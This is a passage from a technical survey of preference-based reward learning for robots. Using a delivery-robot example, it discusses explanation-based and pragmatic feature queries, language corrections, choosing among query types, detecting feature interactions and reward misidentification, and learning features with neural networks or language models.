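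The extra question may also have improved the choices themselves. In a pilot study, the estimated consistency β of the choices was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. For a reward gap of 0.5 on the study's scale, this difference raises the probability of a truthful choice from 69% to 94%. Participants thought explaining their choices helped them compare, but the program had also selected pairs that differed in fewer features, which are easier to judge, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

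Basu and colleagues also let users skip the feature question when they weren't sure. In simulations with one set of true weights, this raised the probability that the robot gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also accounted for predicted skips in choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.23. A more realistic response model therefore doesn't guarantee better learning. The researchers suspect that theirs interacted poorly with volume removal, their rule for choosing questions.

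### Learning from what people leave out

A person who explains a choice also suggests that the features they don't mention didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create extra comparisons. In its main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in features such as colour, shape and weight. If someone prefers one mushroom because of its colour and shape, the program swaps the two mushrooms' weights and assumes that the person would still give the same answer. The program can swap or leave alone each of the k unmentioned features, so one answer yields 2ᵏ − 1 new comparisons, or 31 when five features are unmentioned.

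This can solve the earlier problem of crowds and tiled floors always occurring together. Suppose the user prefers an empty carpeted corridor to a crowded tiled one and says "because of the crowd". The program swaps the floors and adds the comparison "an empty tiled corridor is better than a crowded carpeted one". The robot now has evidence that crowds are worse than tiles, although it never showed the user a corridor with only one of the two.

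The inference can be wrong if an unmentioned feature did affect the choice. The user who chose the on-time interruption over a crowd and a four-minute delay gave the reason "because it arrives on time". The program therefore treats interruptions and crowds as irrelevant and makes three new comparisons. Two are correct, but swapping only the crowd gives "interrupting someone in a crowded corridor and arriving on time is better than arriving four minutes late", which implies p + c < 4, when the true sum is 7.5. In general, all the swapped comparisons are correct only if the mentioned features favour the chosen scenario by more than the sum of the absolute values of the unmentioned features' contributions.

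Whether a user mentions a feature can also depend on how much its values differ. A user may not mention a one-minute difference in lateness and still care a great deal about thirty minutes. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the two values in the original pair. They note that a program could instead try every possible value, but this would assume that the feature is irrelevant in general. Even if the program swaps only the two original values, a designer shouldn't count the new comparisons as independent evidence. If the user forgot to mention an important feature, the program could repeat that mistake in many of the 31 comparisons and wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the feature doesn't matter.

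Peng and colleagues combine these comparisons with direct questions about each feature, such as "Do you prefer the colour of mushroom A or mushroom B?" With an additive reward, the answer shows which value of a feature is better, but not how much the feature matters relative to others. Such questions would be of little use for the delivery robot, because lateness and interruptions are already known to be bad.

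In simulations with six features, the combined method learned faster than plain comparisons, especially when only one or three of the features affected the reward. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 converted descriptions written by people into lists of relevant features. A user study with 36 people, 12 per method, gave similar results. Participants who answered the combined questions didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons.

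This is weak evidence that the extra answers take no extra time. The group that answered the feature questions but wrote no descriptions took significantly longer than the comparison group, even though it had less to do than the group with the combined questions. The groups were small, so differences between the people in them may explain this. The task also suited the method, because the researchers gave participants the reward functions to use. An unmentioned feature often had a weight of exactly zero, whereas users with their own preferences may leave out features that matter a little.

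### "A bit slower"

The user can also watch a single trajectory and say how to improve it. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network and a language model to represent trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space. The training data are pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ, such as "move faster". Training aligns the sentence's vector with the change from the first trajectory's vector to the second's. When a user later comments on a trajectory, the program adds the comment's vector to the trajectory's vector to represent an imagined, improved version.

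The program then assumes that the user prefers the improved trajectory to the original and to the versions that other comments would have produced. It learns from both kinds of comparison with the logistic model. Suppose the delivery robot interrupts someone, goes through a crowd and arrives late, and the user says "don't interrupt people". The comparison with the original shows only that interruptions are bad. The comparison with the version that "avoid the crowd" would have produced suggests that p is greater than c, but only if the user thought of both improvements and picked the more important one.

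The robot learns little about amounts from comments. The training pushes the vector of every sentence towards the same length, so "a bit slower" and "much slower" have almost equally strong effects. An additive reward with a single weight for speed also can only represent "slower is better", which would make the robot crawl. A reward that has a preferred value for each feature, and decreases as the feature moves away from that value, would fit better. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, tested rewards of this form, in which the robot learns both the preferred values and the weights.

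Hirota and colleagues tested comments against plain comparisons in a study of ten people, who taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 answers in each format and rated the robot's best trajectory after every five. The ratings were significantly higher overall with comments (p < 0.05), and the scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher on average. Participants also spent 11.3% less time per question with comments, even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Still, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and only six found comments convenient.

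This is the only one of these studies in which the richer answer was also faster. However, the program chose the pairs for comparison at random, so comments might have a smaller advantage over well-chosen pairs. Using comments also required the researchers to first collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences for this one kitchen scene. The method can only interpret comments about objects that appeared in training, and it cannot yet handle comments about several features at once or vague ones such as "Be careful around that stove."

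### Choosing the type of question

Whether a richer answer is worthwhile depends on how much time it adds. By the estimates above, a slider answer carries about 1.7 times as much information as a plain choice. If the user spends 30 seconds watching two videos and 5 seconds choosing, a slider that takes another 5 seconds makes the question only 14% longer, so it gives more information per minute. If the question is a short text that takes 5 seconds to read and answer, the slider doubles the time, and two plain questions would give more information. None of these user studies gave each format the same total time, which would be the fairest test.

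A robot can also choose the type of question as it learns. Callaghan describes INQUIRE, a program that chooses between four types: demonstrations, corrections of a trajectory, comparisons and good-or-bad ratings. The program treats each answer as a choice that accepts some trajectories and rejects others:

P(answer | w) = Σ over accepted exp(β w·φ) / Σ over accepted and rejected exp(β w·φ)

In a comparison, the user accepts one trajectory and rejects the other. In a correction, the user accepts the corrected trajectory and rejects the original. In a demonstration, the user accepts one trajectory and rejects every other one the robot could have taken. A demonstration that singles out one of 1,000 routes could therefore provide up to 10 bits of information. Because all four types have the same kind of response model, the program can compute the expected information gain of each possible question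 and ask the best one.

In three of the four simulated tasks, INQUIRE asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. It learned more accurate weights, on average across the tasks, than programs that used only one type of question or always started with three demonstrations. The advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

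The program can also account for the user's effort by dividing the information gain by the logarithm of an effort score. Callaghan set the scores at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating, and the program then asked for more ratings. These scores are examples, not measurements of people's effort. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between them. A demonstration's score is four times a rating's, but the program will choose the demonstration if it provides more than 1.9 times as much information.

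A simulated teacher gave all these answers and always chose the best response, and the program assumed the same high consistency for all four types of answer. Callaghan points out that people make different mistakes with each type. A mediocre demonstration still shows roughly what the user wants, whereas a mistaken rating means the opposite of what the user intended. If demonstrations are harder to give well than the program assumes, it will overestimate how much it can learn from them and ask for too many.

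Letting the robot choose between types of request isn't always better than using one type, even with a perfect teacher. In later simulations of arranging pizza toppings, Callaghan gave the robot and teacher a reward with six features and a preferred value for each. The average reward was 0.998 when the robot asked only for demonstrations and 0.926 when it chose the type. Eleven people later taught robots that chose between the four types, but that study compared forms of the reward function, so it doesn't show whether choosing between types helps. The simulations also exclude people whose behaviour differs from what they want, such as drivers who prefer an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they do. A program that treats demonstrations as highly informative would learn the wrong weights from these people with high confidence.

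## What if the features interact or one is missing?

The delivery robot's reward has the same penalty p for every interruption. Suppose the user's actual penalty is 5 for interrupting someone working alone and 9 for interrupting someone in a video meeting. No additive reward over interruptions, crowds, lateness and meetings can reproduce this difference.

### A test that uses only pairwise questions

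Additive independence is a condition about gambles, but two ordinary questions can be enough to refute additivity. The robot asks whether it is better to interrupt someone and arrive on time or to arrive six minutes late. It asks this once with no meeting under way, and once with a meeting under way in both scenarios. If the reward is additive, the meeting adds the same amount m to both scenarios, so the gap is

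(−5 + m) − (−6 + m) = 1

The user should therefore pick the interruption both times. But the user in the example has a gap of −9 − (−6) = −3 when there is a meeting, and switches to the late delivery.

The test works because it compares the penalty for an interruption with the penalty for lateness. For the earlier user, an interruption and a crowded corridor together cost 10 instead of 7.5. This user prefers no interruption in either kind of corridor, so questions about interruptions alone never reveal the interaction. But an interruption adds 5 to the penalty in an empty corridor and 7.5 in a crowded one, so this user also switches when the alternative is a six-minute delay, choosing the interruption in an empty corridor and the delay in a crowded one.

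An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reward is additive. If the alternative were a twelve-minute delay, the user would pick the interruption with or without a meeting. The designer should therefore choose a delay close to the current estimate of p, slightly above it to detect a higher penalty and slightly below it to detect a lower one. Even a user who passes all these tests may judge gambles differently from what an additive reward predicts, like the earlier user whose annoyance grew as the square root of the total penalty.

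A changed answer doesn't prove an interaction either, because people make mistakes. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a user with an additive reward picks the interruption 73% of the time in both versions. If the robot asks each version once, the two answers differ 39% of the time. The chance of switching from the interruption to the delay when the meeting starts is 20% for this user and 70% for the user who minds meetings. One switch is therefore some evidence of an interaction, but far from enough to refute the additive model.

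The robot has to ask both versions repeatedly, and smaller interactions need more repetitions. If a meeting adds 2 to the penalty, the share of interruptions falls from 73% to 27%, and about 15 independent answers to each version give an 80% chance of a significant result. If it adds only 1, the share falls to 50%, and each version needs about 66 answers for the same chance. A designer who tests many pairs of features also has to allow for false alarms. Ten features make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two would seem to interact by chance.

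It matters whether the share falls below 50%, because less consistent answers alone can't bring it that low, at least if the robot randomises the order of the scenarios. If users find meetings hard to imagine, their answers may become less consistent, and the share could fall from 73% to 60% without any change in preferences.

### The weight that a wrong model learns

If a program assumes an additive reward and treats answers as hard constraints, it gets p < 6 from the question without a meeting and p > 6 from the question with one, so no weights fit both answers. With slack or a logistic model, it still returns a value for p, but that value is a compromise that depends on the questions. The table shows the estimate of p after many answers if the program assumes β = 1 and every question compares an interruption with the same delay.

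| Share of questions with a meeting | Six-minute delay | Eight-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.7 |

None of these values is the user's penalty in either situation. With p = 6.5, the robot accepts a six-minute delay to avoid an interruption whose penalty is 5, for a loss of 1. It also interrupts a meeting, where the penalty is 9, to save seven minutes, for a loss of 2. More answers of the same kind only narrow the program's estimate around the compromise.

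The interaction can also make the user's answers look careless. Suppose half the questions involve a meeting, and the program estimates the user's consistency, β, as well as p from questions about both delays. The estimates are p = 7 and β = 0.45, although the user's true β is 1. A low estimate of β is therefore a reason to look for an interaction. The designer can fit the answers with and without meetings separately and check whether the two estimates of p differ by more than chance would explain.

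The same compromise arises if the feature list omits meetings, but then the designer can't split the answers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a program that can't observe a feature affecting the true reward can instead use an irrelevant feature that happens to vary with the missing one. The learned reward may then predict new answers almost perfectly and still produce bad behaviour when the robot optimises it.

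Suppose most meetings in the questions take place behind glass walls, and the program has a feature for glass walls but none for meetings. It learns a penalty for interrupting people behind glass. The learned reward predicts the user's answers well as long as the questions come from the same building. But when the robot plans with this reward, it chooses rooms with solid walls and interrupts the meetings inside them. Predicting held-back answers is therefore a weak check, and it is better to plan routes with the learned reward and ask the user about those.

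### Terms for small groups of features

If the designer knows which features interact, the simplest remedy is to add their product as a new feature:

r = −p × (interruptions) − c × (crowds) − (minutes late) − q × (interruptions during a meeting)

This reward is still a weighted sum, so the earlier discussion of inequalities, response models and the choice of questions all applies. The two test questions give p < 6 and p + q > 6, so q must be positive.

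A generalised additive independence (GAI) model extends this idea to features with many values. It is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of features, and the groups may overlap. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, give the example of a meal. The choice of starter depends on the main course, the choice of wine also depends on the main course, and the dessert is independent of the rest:

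u = u₁(starter, main course) + u₂(main course, wine) + u₃(dessert)

They also show why adding products of single-feature scores isn't always enough. Their diner likes lamb with red wine best and beef least. Lamb with white wine and vegetables with either wine are equally good and rank in between. If each food had one score for all wines, lamb and vegetables would need the same score, because they are equally good with white wine. But then they would also be equally good with red wine, and the diner prefers lamb with red. A separate value for every combination of food and wine solves the problem.

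More flexible models have more numbers to learn. The table shows how many each model has for the earlier example of five features with four values each, once the scale and offset are fixed.

| Model | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Additive | 14 |
| One pair of features interacts | 23 |
| One group of three interacts | 68 |
| All ten pairs interact | 104 |
| Any combination may interact | 1,022 |

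Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable in practice to ask about terms with more than three features. Their method uses gambles between fully described outcomes, but within each question, most features have the same value in every outcome.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, object that people can't compare full outcomes with more than a handful of features. Shorter questions are harder to design than in the additive case, because terms of a GAI model that share a feature have no meaning on their own. In the meal example, we can add any function of the main course to u₁ and subtract it from u₂ without changing the total. Braziunas and Boutilier show that this can reverse which of two combinations has the higher value within a term, so a question about one term in isolation has no definite answer.

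They solve this by fixing the values of the neighbours, which are the other features that share a term with any feature in the question. To ask about starters and main courses, the program specifies one standard wine and leaves out dessert. They prove that the answer holds for every dessert. Only the questions that put the terms on a common scale have to describe full outcomes. They applied the method to a configuration problem with 26 variables, choosing questions by their expected value of information, and found it fast enough for interactive use. This shows that the computation is feasible, but not that people can answer the questions accurately.

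These methods all require the designer to know the groups beforehand. The pairwise test can help find them, but only with the repetitions described above.

### Rewards that find interactions themselves

Other models learn the interactions from the answers. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) does this with a tree of yes-or-no tests. For the delivery robot, the tree might test whether the robot is interrupting someone and, if so, whether a meeting is under way. Each path ends in a leaf with a single reward, such as −5 or −9, so a designer can read the interaction from the tree.

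Bewley and Lecue's program first estimates the overall quality of each trajectory from the comparisons. It then grows a tree by splitting leaves, each time choosing the feature and threshold that best explain those estimates, and finally prunes the tree with a penalty for each leaf. They report that it learned efficiently on four benchmark problems, with both artificial and human answers, but also that it sometimes failed.

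A tree is a poor fit for features that don't interact. An additive reward needs only three weights for three on-off features with separate penalties, but a tree needs eight leaves to represent every sum. The program also has to infer which moments made a trajectory good or bad, and it spreads the trajectory's estimated quality evenly over the time steps. A harmless corridor that the robot usually passes on the way to an interruption will therefore receive part of the penalty.

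*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that assumes only that similar trajectories have similar rewards. A Gaussian process treats each trajectory's reward as uncertain, and the correlation between two trajectories' rewards shrinks as the distance d between their features grows. Apart from an adjustment that fixes the offset, the correlation is exp(−θd²), where θ determines how quickly it shrinks. When the user prefers one delivery to another, the estimated rewards of the preferred delivery and similar ones rise.

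One example is a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, while the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. In simulations of a car and a tossing robot, the Gaussian process also learned more from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones.

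However, a Gaussian process learns little about trajectories unlike those in the questions. With θ = 0.05, two deliveries that differ only by two minutes of lateness have a correlation of 0.82, but at twenty minutes the correlation is practically zero. If the user has only compared deliveries up to ten minutes late, the model has almost no information about one that is thirty minutes late. An additive reward with a weight per minute predicts a penalty of 30, which may be wrong but is usable. The number of trajectories needed to cover the possibilities also grows quickly with the number of features, which Bıyık and colleagues assume is small.

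A compromise is to keep the weighted sum and learn one more feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated car with four hand-written features: staying in the lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The extra feature is the output of a small neural network whose inputs are the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

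Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen by the program and 75 standard test questions. For each driver, the researchers trained the network on 70 of the first 100 answers and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy on the test questions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. Adding more learned features brought no significant further improvement.

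These gains suggest that the hand-written features missed something many of the drivers cared about. But the network fits about 600 adjustable numbers to only 70 answers, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns. The test trajectories were also optimal for random weights on the hand-written features, not for the learned reward, so the accuracy figures can't rule out the kind of failure in the glass-wall example. Katz and colleagues examined the best trajectories under the learned rewards, but only qualitatively.

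None of these models can learn about something the robot doesn't sense. A tree, a Gaussian process or a neural network can learn that interruptions are worse during meetings only if its inputs indicate, at least indirectly, whether a meeting is under way.

### When context changes the importance of a feature

In many interactions, the context simply makes one feature matter more or less. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a kitchen robot that must keep its distance from a hot stove but not from a cold one. They argue that the user's underlying preference for safety over efficiency stays the same and only the importance of the distance changes.

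They therefore replace each feature φᵢ with a calibrated feature φ′ᵢ, a small neural network whose inputs are the original feature and the full state. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

r(s) = Σ wᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

For the delivery robot, the calibrated value of an interruption could be 1 for a person working alone and 1.8 for a person in a meeting. With a weight of −5, these values contribute −5 and −9 to the reward. The reward is the same whether we attribute the difference to the feature or to the weight, but separating the two is useful if the same pattern applies again with different weights. If the user later decides that all interruptions are twice as bad, the robot can keep the ratio of 1.8 and relearn only the weight.

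To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the user two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature. The user can also answer that they are equal. In the kitchen, the user would call two positions equal if the stove is off in both, even if one is much closer to the stove. Each answer gives only the order of the two states, so the robot estimates the size of the difference with the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for ordinary comparisons. It then learns the weights from a separate set of ordinary pairwise questions.

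Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated answers on three tasks in which a robot arm carried a block of variable weight, a cup of variable fullness or a utensil of variable sharpness. Each task had three features, such as the distance to a laptop or a person. The baselines learned a shared representation from ordinary comparisons under 1, 10, 25 or 50 different training rewards. Every method first received 100 questions if one feature depended on context, or 300 if all three did. The researchers then measured how well each method learned ten new rewards.

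With five to ten further questions, the calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the best baseline. The researchers also report that their method needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, but this comparison excludes the initial questions. For example, if both methods used 100 initial questions and then needed 10 and 100 preference questions, the totals would be 110 and 200. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. In the tests where only one did, the method was also given the identity of that feature, so all the initial questions could be about it. The simulated rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so the method started with the right form of model.

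In the user study, 12 people taught the robot how far to stay from a person or a stove, depending on the sharpness of a utensil or the heat of the stove. They answered 100 questions for each feature, then rated four unlabelled versions: the original feature and calibrated features trained on 25, 50 or all 100 answers. They rated every calibrated version significantly higher than the original, and the version trained on 50 answers significantly higher than the one trained on 25. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers.

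The participants also differed from each other. For the distance to a person, six had broadly the same preference and the other six had five different variants. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own variant. A designer therefore can't assume that the effects of context learned from one group of users hold for everyone. The study shows that people can answer these questions, but it didn't compare the method with the baselines or test the robot's behaviour with a complete learned reward.

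Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that random questions can miss important situations. In the simulations, some calibrated features did not capture that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The method also still needs someone to supply original features that people can understand.

### Who supplies the features?

The designer usually writes the feature list, but a language model can propose one. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) built OPEN, a system that learned what news articles people like to read. GPT-4 proposed ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. A Bayesian program then learned the features' weights in an additive reward, starting with a wider range of possible weights for the higher-ranked features.

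The program compared options with two features each. Ten features make 45 such options and 990 possible pairs, few enough for the program to check every pair and choose the one with the highest information gain. GPT-4 then turned that pair into a plain-language question and wrote an example for each option. After each answer, the program updated the weights with the Bradley–Terry model.

About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted these choices better than versions in which GPT-4 chose the pairs itself or made the predictions from the same conversation. It also did better than a version that confused users by showing them the raw list of features for each option. The statistical model therefore seems to have helped by keeping track of the weights, and the language model by making the questions understandable.

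When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, open-ended questions worked far better than pairwise ones. They let users mention things that aren't on the feature list, but OPEN couldn't use those because its ten features stayed fixed throughout the conversation. Handa and colleagues suggest that future versions could look for new features when the model's uncertainty remains high. GPT-4's examples may also contain details outside the list, which can influence the answers as details in a video can.

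Another approach does without a feature list. In *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), the program keeps a probabilistic estimate of how much the user likes each item in a collection. It picks an item's description, and a language model turns it into a question for the user. A second language model estimates how strongly the answer implies each item's description, and the program updates its estimates accordingly. This works for recommending items from a collection, but it doesn't produce weights that a robot can use to plan new deliveries.

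Robots can also learn features from what users do or say. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) derives them from the actions users take while exploring a robot's possible behaviours. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from spoken corrections, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, extend it to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations rather than from pairwise questions.

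The paper's simulations show that adding features isn't always enough. On a scale from 0 (worst behaviour) to 1 (best), an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

Removing a feature is riskier than adding one, because later answers can't give a removed feature a weight. Merker and colleagues' program reduces this risk by keeping a feature in the model even if the language model classifies it as irrelevant, so enough contrary answers can still move its weight away from zero. This works only for questions without an explanation, because when the robot asks the user to focus on certain features, the program treats the others as having no effect on the answer. The program also can't add features to the list of candidates it is given.

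A designer who adds a feature halfway through can reuse the earlier answers if the program stored the complete scenarios. The program calculates the new feature for each scenario and fits the weights again. For example, the designer can add a feature for whether a meeting is under way if users could see the meeting in the video. If they only read "one interruption, on time", they had to imagine the rest, so the robot has to ask again.
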